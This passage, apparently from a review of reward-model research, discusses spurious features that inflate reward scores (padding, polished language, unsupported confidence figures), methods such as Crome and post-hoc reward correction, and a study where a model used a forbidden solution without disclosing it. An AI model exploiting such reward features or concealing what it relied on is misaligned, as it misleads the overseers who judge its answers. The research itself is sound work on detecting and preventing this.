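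Across three reward models and three versions of the trained system, between 38% and 48% of explanations passed both tests. For GPT-4o without this training, 35% to 38% passed. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, 25% would pass. More than half of the trained system's explanations were therefore wrong or impossible to confirm by editing. An annotator who saw only untested explanations would be judging many false ones.

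He and colleagues also looked for features that raise scores without improving answers. From 50 pairs of answers, they identified six in RM-Mistral-7B:

- padding an answer with repetition
- using more polished or technical language
- repeating details from the question
- adding related topics that nobody asked about
- sounding more decisive
- adding precise statements of uncertainty

Language models proposed and filtered these features, and no annotator decided whether they should matter. Some are debatable. Stated uncertainty, for example, is useful when it is justified, but in the example that He and colleagues give, the rewritten answer includes "80–90% confidence" with nothing in the question to support that figure. An annotator could distinguish justified from unjustified uncertainty, whereas a general instruction to ignore stated uncertainty would discount both.

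### Training on rewritten answers

Once someone has identified a feature, rewritten answers can teach the reward model how to treat it. He and colleagues take a preference pair, leave the better answer unchanged, and have GPT-4o add one of the six features to the worse one. They then train the reward model to keep preferring the better answer. The next table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests whether reward models wrongly reward tricks such as flattery and broken reasoning. The middle column controls for extra training by using the same amount of ordinary preference data.

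| Reward model | Before | After more ordinary data | After rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of each improvement, so the rewrites added 0.4 to 3.1 points. Scores on JudgeBench, a general test, rose or fell by less than 2 points. RewardHackBench is a harder test than held-out preferences because it includes answers designed to exploit a reward model, but it uses a fixed set of answers.

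The rewrites also create a new correlation, because the added feature always appears in the worse answer. In the Mars example, this is like training only on pairs with a short right answer and a padded wrong one. The loss on those pairs keeps falling as the weight on length drops below zero, so the model can learn to penalise length instead of ignoring it. Adding pairs of answers that differ only in length, labelled as ties, would prevent this.

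*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that includes ties. Crome starts from the causal features, so nobody needs to list the spurious ones.

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the attributes that should determine the quality of an answer, such as factual accuracy.
2. It rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse, changing as little else as possible. The better version wins each new comparison.
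3. The method takes pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
4. The reward model trains on the original pairs and on those new pairs that an ordinary reward model finds difficult or gets wrong.

The third step removes the need to rewrite answers so that only their length changes. When the two answers about Mars are paired with the question "How do I boil an egg?", both are useless, so neither should win, however long it is. Srivastava and colleagues also tried paraphrasing answers and labelling each original and its paraphrase as a tie, but the paraphrase could accidentally change the content.

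The unrelated questions may not stop the reward model from rewarding length. With these questions, the model must learn to ignore accuracy about Mars when the question is about eggs. It could likewise learn to ignore length only when an answer is off topic, and still reward length elsewhere. Even so, versions of Crome with ties outperformed the version without them.

The results below are for a Bradley-Terry reward model based on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons.

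| RewardBench category | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| Difficult chat | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| Safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| Reasoning | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| Average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

Most of Crome's advantage over RRM comes from safety, and it did worse on both kinds of chat. Srivastava and colleagues also tested a distribution shift with reWordBench, which alters the benchmark's text while preserving its meaning, such as by paraphrasing it or adding irrelevant code. A version of Crome that compares two answers directly scored higher on 21 of the 23 alterations. Its accuracy fell almost as much as RRM's relative to the unaltered benchmark (19.8% versus 21.5%), so much of its lead on the altered text comes from its higher accuracy on the original.

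The Crome paper also used the reward models to pick the best of several answers, which is a mild form of optimisation. With 4 answers, GPT-4 judged Crome's pick better 28% of the time, the ordinary reward model's pick better 14% of the time, and the rest ties. With 32 answers, Crome's pick won 45% of the time and the ordinary model's 22%. The ratio stayed at about two to one, so Crome kept its advantage as the selection became stronger. These experiments did not include reinforcement learning, which can optimise much further than choosing among 32 answers.

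Srivastava and colleagues support the method with a theorem showing that the error in the learned reward grows only slowly with the number of spurious features. The theorem assumes that changing a causal feature never changes a spurious one. Real answers often violate this assumption. For example, naming the moons of Mars makes an answer both more informative and longer.

No person judged any feature in these experiments. Gemini chose the causal attributes, and the original preferences came from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by a language model. The results are evidence that correct statements about features can improve a reward model for text, but they don't show how well human annotators would supply such statements. Srivastava and colleagues also found that Crome still beat RRM when a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, chose the attributes and rewrote the answers. Crome scored 85.2% to RRM's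 82.5% on RewardBench, and 67.9% to 64.7% on reWordBench.

### Correcting the reward after a bad answer

The methods discussed so far look for faults in the reward before training a policy on it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, instead start with a trained language model and explain its bad answers by identifying a set of training comparisons rather than a feature.

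Their method represents each answer by the numbers in the reward model's last layer, and each training comparison by the preferred answer's numbers minus the rejected answer's. It then looks for nearby comparisons whose weighted average matches the bad answer's numbers as closely as possible. Because the final score is a weighted sum of those numbers, the same average of the comparisons' reward gaps reproduces the bad answer's score. For example, two comparisons with gaps of 2 and 1 and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 account for a score of 1.6.

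The correction first reverses the reward model's training on the selected comparisons, making their recorded preferences less probable. It then trains the language model on the new reward for the questions it answered badly, with a penalty for changing its answers to the other questions.

Liu and colleagues tested this on dialogue and on summaries of forum posts, using 500 questions to find bad answers. GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with those from the model before reinforcement learning. With a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the correction raised the win rate by 4 to 11 percentage points, for example from 68.0% to 78.5% for a small dialogue model. The test questions were new but came from the same datasets, so the experiments did not test the correction under distribution shift. Another reward model flagged the bad answers, and human evaluations were used only to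 set the score below which an answer counted as bad.

Removing a whole comparison can also remove useful training. Suppose a language model has learned to pad its answers, and the method traces this to the original Mars pair. Reversing the training on that pair weakens both the preference for length and the preference for the right number of moons. If an annotator said "it won because it was right, not because it was long", the learner could keep the preference for the right number and drop the one for length. Liu and colleagues did not collect such explanations.

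Some faults can't be corrected from the text alone because it lacks the information the reward model needs. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave a language model maths problems along with a solution it was told not to use. When a reward model picked the best of 16 answers, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of answers that disclosed using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The reward model couldn't distinguish answers that relied on the solution without disclosing it from honest ones. The researchers therefore replaced the solution with an unrelated one, checked whether the language model's answer changed, and added the result to the reward model's input. This reduced misleading explanations, but they had to specify the forbidden information in advance.
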